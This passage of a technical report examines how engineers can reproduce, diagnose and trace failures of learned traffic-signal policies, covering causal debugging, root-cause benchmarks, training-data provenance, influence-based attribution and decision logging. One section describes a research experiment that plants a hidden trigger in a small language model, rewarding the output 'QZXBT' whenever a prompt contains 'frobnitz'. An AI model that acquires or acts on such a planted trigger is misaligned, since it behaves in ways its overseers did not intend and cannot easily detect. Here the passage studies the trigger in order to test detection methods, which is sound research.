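| 30 | 12 and 13 | Change to east-west | 10 and 12 | Keep east-west |
| 45 | 15 and 12 | Change to north-south | 13 and 9 | Change to north-south |
| 60 | 14 and 15 | Change to east-west | 12 and 12 | Keep north-south |

During the original failure, the lights change every 15 seconds, and 29 vehicles are waiting after a minute. In the rerun, the lights change every 30 seconds, and 24 vehicles are waiting after a minute. If vehicles keep arriving at the same rate, both patterns continue indefinitely. The failure is needless switching, and it doesn't appear in the rerun because a single car is missing. The engineer might reasonably conclude that the policy is fine.

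Real traffic is less regular, and random arrivals would probably break up the bad pattern after a while. They would also make the event harder to reproduce, because the simulator would have to match which cars arrived and when. A well-matched simulator doesn't solve this. Even the two matched simulators in Sim2Signal could differ by up to 19 seconds in average travel time, and simulators that agree on an hourly average can still differ in the length of the queue at a particular second.

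Nobody seems to have measured this drift for a real traffic failure. The closest evidence is the Feynman experiment, because a language model also uses its own earlier output as input. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers were 1,000 tokens long, and by the end the two groups had split into 80 different texts.

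An engineer can avoid the drift by giving the policy the recorded readings in order, instead of readings from simulated traffic. This shows whether the policy makes the same choices again, but not what a better choice would have achieved, because the later readings come from traffic that the original choice produced.

### Testing suspects by intervention

If a failure happens often enough on a test bench, engineers can look for its cause without making it happen on demand. Fariha and colleagues' method starts by running a program many times with the same input and recording events in each run, such as two processes overlapping or a function returning nothing. It then keeps the events that occurred in every failed run and in no successful one.

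Most of these events are side effects. In Npgsql, a program that connects applications to a database, 14 events matched the failures perfectly, but only three belonged to the chain that led to the crash. To find those three, the method reruns the program and prevents some of the suspected events, for instance by delaying one process so that it no longer overlaps with another. If the program stops failing, at least one of the blocked events was the cause; otherwise, none of them was. The method also uses the order of events to rule out some of them without separate tests. In Npgsql, it needed five rounds to find that two processes were using the same variable at once.

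The researchers also tried the method on three of Microsoft's internal systems. Parts of these had failed now and then for several months, and their developers couldn't identify the exact causes.

| System | Cause | Suspected events | Events in the causal chain | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre network control | Two random numbers happened to match | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Software build and test platform | Two events in the wrong order | 25 | 3 | 10 |
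| Health reporting for services | Race condition | 93 | 10 | 40 |

The developers confirmed all three explanations. A standard method that tests suspects in groups and ignores the order of events would have needed up to 5, 15 and 70 rounds. Those are worst cases, while the table gives actual results, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage.

Another test case is especially close to a transient failure at a signal. An application stored data that expired after one second, and it normally finished its work before then. Occasionally a brief fault elsewhere slowed one task, so the data expired before the application needed it, and the application failed. The method traced the failure back through a chain of seven events in 15 rounds.

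The method's main limitation is that it needs many failures. For Npgsql and one other program, the researchers collected 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones. A signal that fails once in 10,000 cycles would take about 17 months to fail 50 times. The method is therefore more useful for faults in the software around a policy, which engineers can run thousands of times on a bench, than for a fault that occurs only at one junction. It also assumes a single root cause, and it can find that cause only if the recorded events include it.

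A related approach is to change the configuration instead of the events. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) gives an example with three runs of a machine-learning program, two good and one bad. The bad run was the only one that used a learning method called gradient boosting and the only one that used version 2.0 of a software library, so either could have been the cause. New runs showed that gradient boosting worked well with version 1.0 and that other learning methods failed with version 2.0, so the cause was the library version.

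A city could use this approach after a half-finished update, when junctions differ in both policy and software version. But the approach rules out a possible cause after a single successful run. If the failure is intermittent, a run with the faulty version may succeed by chance, and the search will move on to something that didn't cause the failure. Each configuration would therefore need many runs, and the rarer the failure, the more runs it would need.

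### Deciding which component is to blame

At a junction with cameras, a bad decision could come from the camera software, the policy or the way the two interact. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied the same problem in a system that captioned photographs (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2017). One component listed the objects and activities in the picture, another turned the list into possible captions, and a third picked the best one.

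Workers hired online corrected the output of one component by hand. The researchers let the rest of the system continue from there, and other workers judged the new caption. This measured how much a better component would help before anyone built it. Across 1,000 photographs, corrections to the three components improved the results by 18, 3 and 27 percent. The designers had expected the component that detected objects to matter most, but correcting the one that picked the caption helped more.

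It may be unclear which component caused a particular mistake. One image-captioning system mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. Its first component had listed the blender with only moderate confidence, the second had written an implausible sentence about it, and the third had chosen that sentence anyway. Correcting one component's output can even make the final result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the system described a person instead of a bear, because the second component rated a bear with glasses as unlikely.

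Engineers could test a traffic signal in a similar way by counting the vehicles in recorded video by hand and giving the policy the correct numbers. If the policy then makes a good choice, the camera software is probably at fault. But if the cameras have always missed a fifth of the vehicles on one road, and the policy was trained on their counts, it may have learned to compensate. In that case, the correct numbers would lead it to give that road too much green time, and an engineer might blame the policy even though it had adapted well to the faulty counts.

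### Automated root-cause tools

Several research groups now test whether software can find the cause of a failure from its records. The tests mostly concern internet services made up of many small cooperating programs, where one broken program can cause errors in several others.

*DataTrace* (2026) says that even strong language models find the cause in well under half of the cases in OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a test of five models on the same benchmark, in which stronger models still made the most common kinds of mistake and better prompts alone didn't remove them.

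A newer and more encouraging comparison, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 methods on the same 90 cases from eight public datasets and counted how often each method's first answer named a component at fault. It ran the language-model methods on up to three mid-priced models.

| Type of method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Language model that decides for itself how to investigate | 65–77% |
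| Specialised tools that guide a language model through set steps | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random guess | 5.5% |

The best single run, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, got 88.9 percent right and took less than five minutes per case. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier OpenRCA results, because the cases and the scoring differ.

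Diagnostic tools that follow fixed steps can miss the cause of a failure. In one online shop, other programs could no longer reach the program that tracked stock. The stock program reported no errors because it had stopped receiving requests, while the shopping cart program reported hundreds of refused connections. A specialised tool whose procedure never checked the logs identified the shopping cart program as the cause. Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen unusually, so they ranked the stock program's falling request count second to last out of 373. A vehicle detector stuck at zero could mislead such methods in the same way, because it also stops registering activity without reporting an error.

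The tools' own results are not always reproducible. When Bi and colleagues ran a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, three times on the same cases, the two more elaborate versions got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this share fell to 7 or 8 percent. An investigator using a weaker model should therefore run it more than once before trusting the answer.

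A correct answer can also rest on poor reasoning. *DataTrace* reports that a large share of correct answers lacked proper support when the second version of OpenRCA checked the steps behind them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) similarly criticizes existing tests for overlooking whether a tool has worked out how the fault spread. This matters for a city because an engineer who replaces a part because of a lucky guess won't know what to look for next time.

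The high scores also depend on which failures enter the test. Bi and colleagues told each method when the failure had happened. They also left out 56 of the 542 cases they examined because the records showed no sign of the fault, which was a sensible way to make the test fair. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected public incident reports from five cloud services. They had to discard the many reports that recorded only that the problem was over, because a benchmark needs a known cause to score against. The failure that witnesses described in Denver, whose only possible log entry is from a different day, would probably not have qualified for either collection.

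## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

If an engineer gives a policy the recorded readings and it makes the same bad choice, the choice came from the policy, but the test doesn't explain why the policy makes it. A learned policy has no written rule to look up, so the engineer has to find out what produced its weights. The cause could be the traffic data, a simulator setting, the reward or the random seed, which is the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices.

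*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* reports that, on one simulated traffic pattern, a learned policy caused slightly longer delays than actuated control for two left turns that each carried only 60 vehicles an hour. No line of code gives these turns low priority. The researchers suggest that the cause is the reward, which penalises the total delay of all vehicles. For example, if making 60 drivers an hour wait 20 seconds longer saved 1,000 drivers on the main road two seconds each, total delay would fall by 800 seconds an hour and the policy would get a better reward. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the reward and retraining the policy.

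A reward is one short formula that anyone can read, but to find a cause in the training data, an engineer needs a record of where the data came from, how people or software changed it, and which version of the policy it shaped. This record is called the training-data provenance.

### From the detector to the installed policy

Suppose a city measures the evening traffic on a main road on ten days. The average is 1,800 vehicles an hour, but on one day the detector recorded only 1,350 because it reported nothing for about a quarter of the hour. That low reading passes through several steps before it can affect a junction, and evidence of what happened can be lost at any of them.

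The original recording would show the gap if it contained time-stamped counts and the detector's status. If the city keeps only hourly totals, the total of 1,350 could be mistaken for the count from a quiet evening.

A cleaning script then prepares the data, and might delete the low reading, fill the gap or leave the figure alone. To find out which, an engineer needs the original file, the exact version of the script and a list of the values it changed. None of these will exist if an analyst corrected a spreadsheet and saved it over the original. Units can also change at this stage. Lourenço and colleagues heard from an industry colleague about an analysis that went wrong when its input switched from monthly to weekly data. A similar switch from hourly to 15-minute totals would turn 1,800 vehicles into 450.

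The cleaned readings go into a demand profile, which sets how many vehicles the simulator sends from each entrance to each exit. A profile that contains only the average doesn't show what traffic was like on a bad day, so the record should list which days and detectors were used and how their readings were combined.

Next, engineers calibrate the simulator by adjusting how simulated drivers accelerate and how much space they leave between cars, until journey times match the real ones. If the low reading has put too few cars on the simulated road, the engineers may have to make the drivers unrealistically slow to reproduce the real delays, and the policy may then learn to give longer greens than real drivers need. An investigator needs the final settings, the measurements used to choose them and the simulator's version. The version matters even if nobody touched the settings, because a new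 release can have different defaults.

The remaining steps are the training itself and what happens to the policy afterwards.

| Step | Record needed | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The full formula with its constants | Someone tries several formulas and notes only one |
| Seed | A seed for every program that makes random choices | The notes contain one seed or none |
| Checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) | Which copy went into service, and why | Staff delete the others to save space |
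| Later updates | The parent version and the new data | Each update overwrites the previous policy |
| Compressed export | The original weights and the conversion settings | The vendor keeps only the compressed file |

The rejected policies are worth keeping. The Manchester researchers trained ten policies for each reward and selected the best. If the selected policy later did something odd, the other nine would show whether the setup usually leads to that behaviour or whether it came from one unlucky run.

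Updates make a behaviour harder to trace because a new version usually starts from the weights of an earlier one. If a policy went into service in 2024 and received updates in 2025 and 2026, its current behaviour may still come from the 2024 data, which the files for the latest update don't contain.

Compressing a policy to fit on a roadside computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, can change which action it chooses when two score almost equally. If the original policy chooses well from the recorded readings and the compressed one chooses badly, compression caused the fault, and nobody needs to search the training data. The comparison takes minutes if someone has kept both files.

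Versioning software can keep much of this together. It calculates hashes of the data, the training code, the simulator settings and the parent policy, and stores them with the new policy. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Years later, an engineer can use it to check whether a file is the one that shaped the policy, as long as the junction's log shows which version of the policy was running. But nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) had this problem with a small language model. The training logs contained hashes of the model's answers instead of the text, so part of the analysis had to use new answers from a saved checkpoint.

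Newer evidence suggests that settings and software versions need at least as much care as the data. Of the 100 reports that Adnan and colleagues read from open-source AI projects, 64 concerned the AI components. In 28 of those 64, developers had to change something outside the production code. Ten changes were to build or runtime settings, seven to library or driver versions, five to prompts, three to training settings and three to datasets. By contrast, 83 percent of the other reports needed changes to production code alone. Developers had trouble reproducing an issue in four cases, and in three of them they solved this by packaging the software with fixed versions of its dependencies. These projects make tools, and bad data may be a more common cause of problems in controllers that are in service.

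### Training data that the policy creates

Even a perfect record of the ten days of measurements would cover only part of what the policy learned from. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own decisions in the simulator and their results, so there may be no fixed dataset to inspect afterwards, unlike with software that learned to recognise cars from labelled pictures.

The policies in the robustness study each trained for 5,000 simulated hours, or nearly seven months of continuous traffic. If a policy chose a phase every ten seconds on average, it made 1.8 million decisions. The computers that ran the simulations kept records of these decisions in temporary buffers and sent them to another computer, which used them to update the policy.

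These records would take up little storage. Each decision involves ten lane counts, eight green times and perhaps a dozen other numbers, such as the action and the reward. At four bytes per number, all 1.8 million decisions would take up about 200 megabytes. Training software typically discards such records after updating the policy because they are not used again in training.

Another option is to keep the seeds and run the training again, but this works only if the rerun repeats every step exactly. That is doubtful with the robustness study's setup, in which several computers simulated traffic in parallel without waiting for one another. If one computer runs slightly slower the second time, its records may arrive after an update instead of before it. The update then produces slightly different weights, so the policy makes different choices and the two training runs diverge.

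### Records that belong to someone else

A city that buys a learned controller may have very few of the records needed to trace its behaviour back to the training data. One company may own the detectors, another may have counted the traffic, and a consultant may have calibrated the simulator. The vendor may treat the reward and the training code as trade secrets. If the consultant's contract ended three years ago, the calibration files may no longer exist.

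There is little published evidence about this in traffic control. The closest probably comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which is based on interviews conducted in 2020 with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who worked in fields such as health, farming and public safety. The researchers call a data problem whose harmful effects build up later in a project a "data cascade". Of the participants, 92 percent had experienced at least one, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project.

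These figures are self-reported, and the researchers found many of the participants through professional networks and personal contacts, so the figures don't show how often AI projects in general go wrong. The individual accounts are more useful here.

Two participants who worked on road safety in India said that if weather moved a camera even slightly, the software could fail to detect traffic violations. Problems like this, which began in the physical world, were the slowest to appear, sometimes taking two or three years. At a junction, perhaps only the maintenance contractor knows when a technician straightened a camera. Without that date, nobody can tell which training recordings came from the wrong angle.

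Poor documentation between organisations had caused cascades for 20.8 percent of participants. One, who worked on clean energy, had to assume the missing timestamps in a power plant's data. The assumed times didn't match the satellite data, and the plant was in the wrong place on the map. "Very hard to tell when you don't own the sensors," the participant said. In another project, people collecting wildlife data forgot to change a setting, so their devices recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes.

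Good notes can prevent such losses with little effort. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a team that had one chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean and wrote down even the time of a lunch break. When the team was later diagnosing a problem, this note saved a large part of the dataset.

For camera software, the chain can go back further, because a vendor may start with a network that someone else trained. Adnan and colleagues cite a study in which people who reused models shared on the website Hugging Face had trouble with provenance and reproducibility. A city could then have a contract with the vendor but no contact with whoever collected the original pictures.

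### When the data doesn't settle the behaviour

Even complete records may not reveal a cause, because training on the same data can produce policies that behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues formalised this problem as underspecification in 2020. As summarised in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that are indistinguishable on ordinary tests but behave differently in use.

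Ordinary tests miss the differences because they use the same kind of data as training. Stress tests look for these differences by examining more than average performance. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have used stress tests to show the effects of underspecification in medical imaging, clinical prediction and language tasks.

In the robustness study, one policy was trained on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On the pattern they shared, the two performed almost equally well, cutting delay across the junction's eight movements by an average of about 24 and 23 percent compared with actuated control. On very different traffic, the narrowly trained policy did worse than actuated control for eastbound vehicles. A city that tested both policies only on the shared pattern would have had no reason to prefer one. This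 is a traffic example of underspecification, though not a pure one, because the policies had different training data.

The seed alone can also make a large difference. Nautiyal used three seeds to train the same small language model to produce a nonsense word in response to a certain prompt. With otherwise identical settings, the finished models did so on 20, 8 and 14 of 20 test prompts.

Provenance can explain less when a behaviour depends on the random seed used in training. Suppose nine seeds out of ten lead to a policy that serves a side road properly, and the tenth leads to one that neglects it. No reading in the data is wrong, so an engineer who examines every file will find nothing to correct. A method that ranks the readings by influence will still rank one of them first.

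In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that several models together gave more consistent and more accurate predictions if they could decline to answer when they disagreed. A junction could run three policies and use a fixed timing plan whenever they chose different phases. That might catch odd behaviour specific to one seed, but it would not catch an error in the data that all three had learned from. Frequent near ties between phases could also keep the junction on the fixed plan much of the time.

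### Estimating the effect of one reading

If the data is a plausible cause, the most direct test is to retrain the policy without the suspect reading and see whether the behaviour changes. The random seed can also change the behaviour, so the engineer should train both versions with several seeds. With five seeds each, testing one reading takes ten training runs. Testing all 1.8 million training records this way would be impractical, but the engineer could test each of the ten measurement days.

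Data attribution tries to estimate the result of such a test without the retraining. The flow measurements are simple enough to show how it works. Their average, 1,800, is the value of θ that minimises the average of this loss over all ten readings x:

ℓ(x, θ) = ½(θ − x)²

The ten readings add up to 18,000, so their average is 1,800. Without the 1,350, the other nine add up to 16,650 and average 1,850. The true effect of removing that reading is to raise the average by 50.

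A method called influence functions estimates this effect from the fitted model alone. It approximates how a quantity f would change if a reading z were missing from n readings:

change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the reading z, which measures how much that loss changes when the model's parameters θ change slightly. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data, and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇f(θ) measures how much the quantity of interest f changes when the parameters change slightly.

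In the example, the model has one parameter and f is θ itself, so ∇f is 1. The second derivative of the loss is also 1. The gradient for the low reading is 1,800 − 1,350 = 450. The estimated change is therefore 450/10 = 45, which gives a new average of 1,845. This is 5 below the true value because the formula divides by ten, although only nine readings would remain.

For one reading among thousands, that error is tiny. It grows when many readings share a fault, which is the kind of case a city would most want to find. Suppose the detector was faulty on five of the ten days, so that five readings are 1,350 and the others are 2,250. The average is again 1,800, and without the five bad readings it would be 2,250, a rise of 450. If an engineer adds up the five separate estimates of 45, the predicted rise is only 225, half the real one.

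The calculation is also much larger for a neural network. For the half a million weights between the Manchester network's hidden layers, H has 250 billion entries, which would take up about a terabyte. Practical methods therefore approximate multiplication by H⁻¹ or avoid it.

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids it by following the training run step by step. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, give its formula:

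TracIn(z) = Σ ηⱼ · ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇ℓ(z, θⱼ)

The sum includes every training step j that used the reading z, and the learning rate ηⱼ sets the size of the step. Suppose the flow estimate is 1,800, the learning rate is 0.01 and the next step uses only the low reading. The step lowers the estimate by 0.01 × 450 = 4.5, and TracIn adds 4.5 to that reading's score.

TracIn doesn't account for what later steps do to this push. In the example, each later step reduces what remains of it by 1 percent, so after 100 more steps only about 1.6 of the 4.5 is left. A reading from early in training can therefore get a high score even if later training has mostly undone its effect.

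TRAK, from 2023, reduces the computation needed for attribution in large networks. It randomly compresses each record's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and then corrects for overlap between the records. Nautiyal calculates that compressing each gradient to only 128 numbers would add an error of about 0.09 to the measured similarity between two gradients, which is comparable to the effect the experiment was designed to detect. The experiment used 65,536 numbers per gradient instead.

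### How far to trust the estimates

The calculation in the flow example starts from a single best answer. A neural network may stop training before it reaches a minimum, and a small change early in training may lead to quite different weights. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) summarises two studies of how this affects influence calculations. Bae and colleagues showed that, in practice, these calculations often approximate something other than the result of retraining without the record. Schioppa and colleagues analysed why the usual interpretation can fail for nonlinear models. An engineer could therefore calculate a reading's score correctly and still be wrong about the effect of removing it.

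Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because removing one record also changes the data that the policy collects afterwards. An engineer can keep all later records as they were and calculate what the policy would have learned from them, or let the altered policy make new decisions and collect new records. Rege proves that the first method can't in general give the result of the second, and that it can even get the direction of the removal's effect wrong.

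To put Rege's argument in terms of traffic, suppose a policy tries a very long green light early in training, a queue builds up on the side road and the reward is poor. The policy then shifts towards shorter greens and gathers more experience with them. If those later records are held fixed, the bad experience may look harmful, because without it the policy would have started from a slightly better position. But if the policy had to collect new records without that experience, it might keep trying long greens and end up worse.

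The problem can be solved if the policy influences later data only through its actions and the log contains enough information about them. A signal policy in a simulator probably meets the first requirement, since simulated cars respond to the lights and not to the policy's weights. To meet the second, the original policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take. If it almost never took those other actions, the log will contain few or no examples of their results. Rege also shows that the two answers get closer when the learning rate is small and the policy keeps some randomness in its choices.

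Hu and colleagues describe their study as the first on data attribution for this kind of training. They avoided the problem by looking at one training round at a time. Within a round, the policy learns from a batch of records it has already collected, so a version of TracIn can score each record's effect on that round's update.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to slow down when it was close behind another. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well, whatever the traffic. Later, they were mostly records in which the car was also close behind another. Near the end, almost all influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. So if a vendor keeps only the last batch of records, investigators using attribution may find nothing, even though the method works and the behaviour came from training.

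The records that did the most harm to learning had wrong advantage estimates, not faulty measurements, meaning the training algorithm had misjudged how much better or worse an action was than the alternatives. In a simple navigation task, for example, good moves got negative estimates and bad moves got positive ones. The equivalent mistake at a junction would not appear in the detector recordings, because the error arises inside the training software.

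*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends attribution across several rounds. The method reduces a record's effect at each later step, as in the flow example, and adds a term for the change in the data the policy later collects. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that a record could look harmful within one round but help in the long run. In a simulated moon landing, two records that helped steady the lander followed this pattern.

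They also checked the predictions by retraining. On two simulated walking robots, they removed groups of records, trained again and measured how well the method had ranked the effects of these removals. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guesses should score about 0.

| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
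| RL-IF with changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn here, but a correlation of about 0.2 is weak, and the test covered only two consecutive training rounds. Weak scores can still improve training, because when software discards thousands of records that are slightly more likely than average to be harmful, many of its individual mistakes cancel out. Liu and colleagues report faster training and better final results from discarding records this way. An investigator who wants to blame one record can't rely on this averaging.

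The bottom two rows are nearly identical. This result and Rege's proof that changes in later data can reverse the answer can both be right, because Liu and colleagues tested only short stretches of training and proved a limit on the effect only for learning rates that shrink over time. It is still unknown whether the effect stays small over the thousands of episodes that a signal policy needs.

### A test with a planted cause

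An attribution method is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer, so Nautiyal planted a known cause. Nautiyal trained a small language model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and, during the first 200, gave some of its answers a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining confirmed that the records that had earned a bonus contributed to the behaviour. Without them, the model produced the word on 7, 3 and 6 fewer of the 20 test prompts with three different seeds. Removing the same number of other records made no difference. But with one seed, the model still produced the word on about 13 of the 20 prompts after the bonus records were removed. It had also seen ten examples of the behaviour in a short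 warm-up before the reinforcement learning, so the bonus was only part of the cause.

The attribution methods mostly identified when the model was learning, and could not identify which records had taught it the nonsense word. Each method ranked the records, and around 40 percent of those at the top had earned a bonus, compared with about 9 percent by chance. But Nautiyal got nearly the same result by ranking the records by gradient size alone, without reference to the word. Among the steps in which the model was learning something, no method did noticeably better than chance.

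An earlier attempt had failed for a simpler reason. To save space, the software had recorded only the first 65,536 values of each gradient. These didn't include the values for the nonsense word, so the scores were meaningless even though they looked normal.

Nautiyal got a more encouraging result by looking only at the gradient for the nonsense word instead of the whole answer. That gradient pointed in the expected direction with all three seeds. This suggests that attribution may work better on a narrow question, such as why the policy extended one particular green light, than on a whole hour of decisions. The evidence comes from one independent researcher and one small language model, and nobody seems to have published a similar test with a planted fault in a signal controller.

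### Repairing the behaviour without the cause

Engineers could reasonably disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. One view is that without provenance, nobody can remove the cause, and the fault will return. Suppose the demand profile with the low reading helped to train policies for 30 junctions, and one policy starts to neglect its junction's main road. A rule that limits waiting times at that junction would leave the other 29 unchanged. If the vendor then trains a new policy on the same profile, the error will affect that one too. Nautiyal's retraining supports this view, since removing the right records reduced the behaviour and removing others had no effect.

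The opposing view is that the city needs a working junction and can get one without explaining the failure. Within days, engineers can add a limit on waiting times that works whether the cause was a bad reading, the reward or the seed. Broader training can also help, as it did in the robustness study, without anyone finding out which records made the narrowly trained policy fail.

Both repairs have weaknesses. A limit on waiting times prevents only the behaviour that someone thought to forbid. Retraining produces a new policy, which may have a new fault that the usual tests miss. If the original failure was rare, the city may wait months to find out whether the new policy is better.

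The stronger case for provenance is that simple records take little effort to keep and can help engineers find out whether other junctions share the cause, which is the most important question. In the invented case, an engineer with the raw counts could find the quarter-hour gap in an afternoon, correct the profile and list every policy that had used it. A few training runs with the corrected profile would then show whether the gap contributed to the behaviour. This doesn't require scoring each of 1.8 million training records, and on present evidence such scores are too unreliable to identify the data responsible. For a dangerous or recurring fault, it makes sense to add the limit first and trace the cause while the limit is in place.

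## What to record so that a failure can be reconstructed

To replay a bad decision or trace it to its training data, an engineer needs a record of which policy was running and what readings it acted on. Ordinary signals already keep detailed logs of what the lights do. But engineers designed those logs for controllers whose rules anyone can look up, so they leave out most of what an investigator would want to know about a learned policy.

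### What signals already record

Traffic signal controllers from several manufacturers log events to the nearest tenth of a second. Each entry has a time, a code for the kind of event and a parameter, such as the number of the phase or detector. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012) lists the codes, which Indiana's transport department and Purdue University worked out with three manufacturers. AASHTO (2014), the association of US state transport officials, counted five manufacturers with such a logger.

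Code 1 marks the start of a green, code 8 the start of a yellow and code 45 a pedestrian's request. Codes 81 and 82 show a detector switching off and on. Other codes cover detector faults, power failures, flashing and manual control.

Because manufacturers use the same codes, software can turn the logs into standard performance measures. Colorado DOT, the state's transport department, offers several on its website. One is pedestrian delay, calculated from the time between a request and the walk signal. Another shows how each green ended. The log has separate codes for a gap in the traffic, reaching the maximum length and a command to end the phase. If a side road's greens keep reaching their maximum, the road probably needs more green time.

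The results aren't always comparable. The Transportation Pooled Fund Program, through which US states jointly fund research, reported that calculations began to differ as more manufacturers adopted the codes. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Li, Hainen and colleagues, 2020) updated the list of codes, so an investigator should check which edition a controller follows.

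The conflict monitor measures the lamp circuits itself, so its fault log provides a partly independent check on the event log, which can differ from what the lamps show. Sturdevant and colleagues warn of this for overlaps, which are signals that can run with more than one phase. The logged colours come from the controller's programming and may not match what drivers see.

### What these logs miss

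In the earlier example, a detector dropped out for one second and the policy changed the lights too soon. If a wire loop under a waiting car failed like this, the event log would show the detector switching off and on again, much as it does when one car pulls away and the next takes its place.

The log might also miss the dropout, because the controller records detector events only after applying any delay or extension. An extension keeps the detector's signal on for a set time after a vehicle leaves, so a two-second extension would cover the whole dropout. The log would show a vehicle there throughout, even if the policy read the detector directly and received the zero.

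The 2012 codes also have no entry for a count. The policy may receive a count of 14 queued vehicles from a camera, but the log records only whether each of up to 64 detector channels is on or off.

A learned policy might work by holding one phase or blocking another, and the log has codes for both. But the controller uses the same codes when coordination with other junctions or an approaching ambulance causes the hold, and the entry doesn't give the source.

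Even the entries about time and power have gaps. When the controller's clock changes, the entry can include a correction of 0 to 255 seconds, but the correction is optional and has no separate field for its direction. The log records a power failure only if the supply falls to 89 volts or less for more than 100 milliseconds. A shorter or shallower dip might disrupt another computer in the cabinet without leaving an entry.

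### A record for every decision

A learned controller therefore needs to write a further record each time its policy chooses an action. The table shows what that record could contain for the one-second dropout. The policy received a count of 7 north-south vehicles instead of 14 and switched to east-west.

| Field | Entry for the dropout | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and serial number | 17:42:10.0, decision 48,211 | What happened first? Is a record missing? |
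| Raw inputs | North-south lanes: 7 and 0 | Did a detector fail? |
| Processed inputs | Queues 7 and 9, waits 20 and 60 seconds | Did software alter the readings? |
| Age of inputs | 0.2 seconds | Were the readings out of date? |
| Scores of all actions | 9.0 and 15.0 | Was it a near tie? |
| Action requested | East-west | What did the policy choose? |
| Action applied | East-west | Did the signals carry it out? |
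| Reason for override | None | Which rule or person intervened? |
| Fingerprints | Hashes of the policy, software and settings | Which version was running? |
| Random state | Not used | Did chance affect the choice? |
| Hardware identity | Serial number of the computer | Do the failures follow one machine? |

The cameras, the policy, the signal controller and the conflict monitor may each have their own clock, so their timestamps may disagree. If the policy's clock is three seconds fast, the lights will appear to change about three seconds before the policy requested it. All the clocks should follow a common source, such as GPS, and each machine should log the size and direction of every correction.

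The serial number goes up by one with each decision. If the times have a gap but the numbers don't, the controller paused. If the numbers also have a gap, it probably made decisions whose records were lost. In the nine-hour roadside test of a four-radar system, about 590 expected cycles were missing from the log, and serial numbers could have helped explain why.

The recorder must save a copy of the input values that the policy used. In the earlier race condition, the policy reads the vehicle counts just after a reset, when they are all zero. If the recorder reads them again two milliseconds later, the record will show the correct counts beside a senseless decision. An engineer will then wrongly blame the policy, which can be worse than having no reading at all.

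Recording the age of the inputs at each decision shows when a controller keeps rereading old counts. If the controller makes a decision every ten seconds, the age would go from 0.2 seconds to 10.2 and then 20.2, while the counts alone might look like steady traffic.

If the controller uses an action mask, the record should contain the scores before and after masking, since a mask can hide a false reading. It should also contain a separate hash of the settings, because they can change while the weights stay the same.

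Many trained policies choose the action with the highest score and use no random numbers. But a language model that chooses signal phases may sample its answer at random, and other software may break ties at random. To reproduce these choices, an engineer needs the state of the random number generator just before the draw. If a server processes several junctions in one batch, the record should also include the batch size, because it can affect rounding.

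Ideally, the controller stores the record before it changes the lights, so that a crash can't erase the record of the decision just before it. Because recording can hide a timing bug, it helps to leave the recorder on permanently. The bug may still be hard to find, but the system that engineers test will have the same recorder as the one on the street.

### Replaying the decision

With this record, an engineer can check the hashes and load the same policy, software and settings. The engineer can then give the policy the recorded inputs and compare the new scores with the recorded ones.

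If the scores match at 9.0 and 15.0, the policy's output followed from its weights and inputs. The engineer can then run the raw readings through the processing software. If that gives the same processed inputs, the software probably didn't introduce the error, and the zero from one lane is the most likely cause. To test this, the engineer can put the seven missing vehicles back and run the policy again. North-south now scores 16.0 and stays green, so the dropout was enough to change the decision.

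If the scores don't match, the cause may be the computer or something missing from the record. The engineer can repeat the calculation on the original computer and on another of the same type. If their results keep differing, that suggests a defective processor. If they now agree, a brief hardware error may still have caused the mismatch, but nobody can confirm it.

One record isn't enough to replay a policy that uses earlier readings, as Manchester's does. The replay has to start early enough to rebuild those readings and any requests that haven't yet taken effect, or start from a saved copy of both.

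Even a perfect decision record leaves out some information. In the example, the zero from one lane could mean a failed detector or an empty road, and only video or a second detector can show which. The record also cannot show what would have happened if the controller had chosen differently, or what other programs on the same computer were doing.

### How much space this takes

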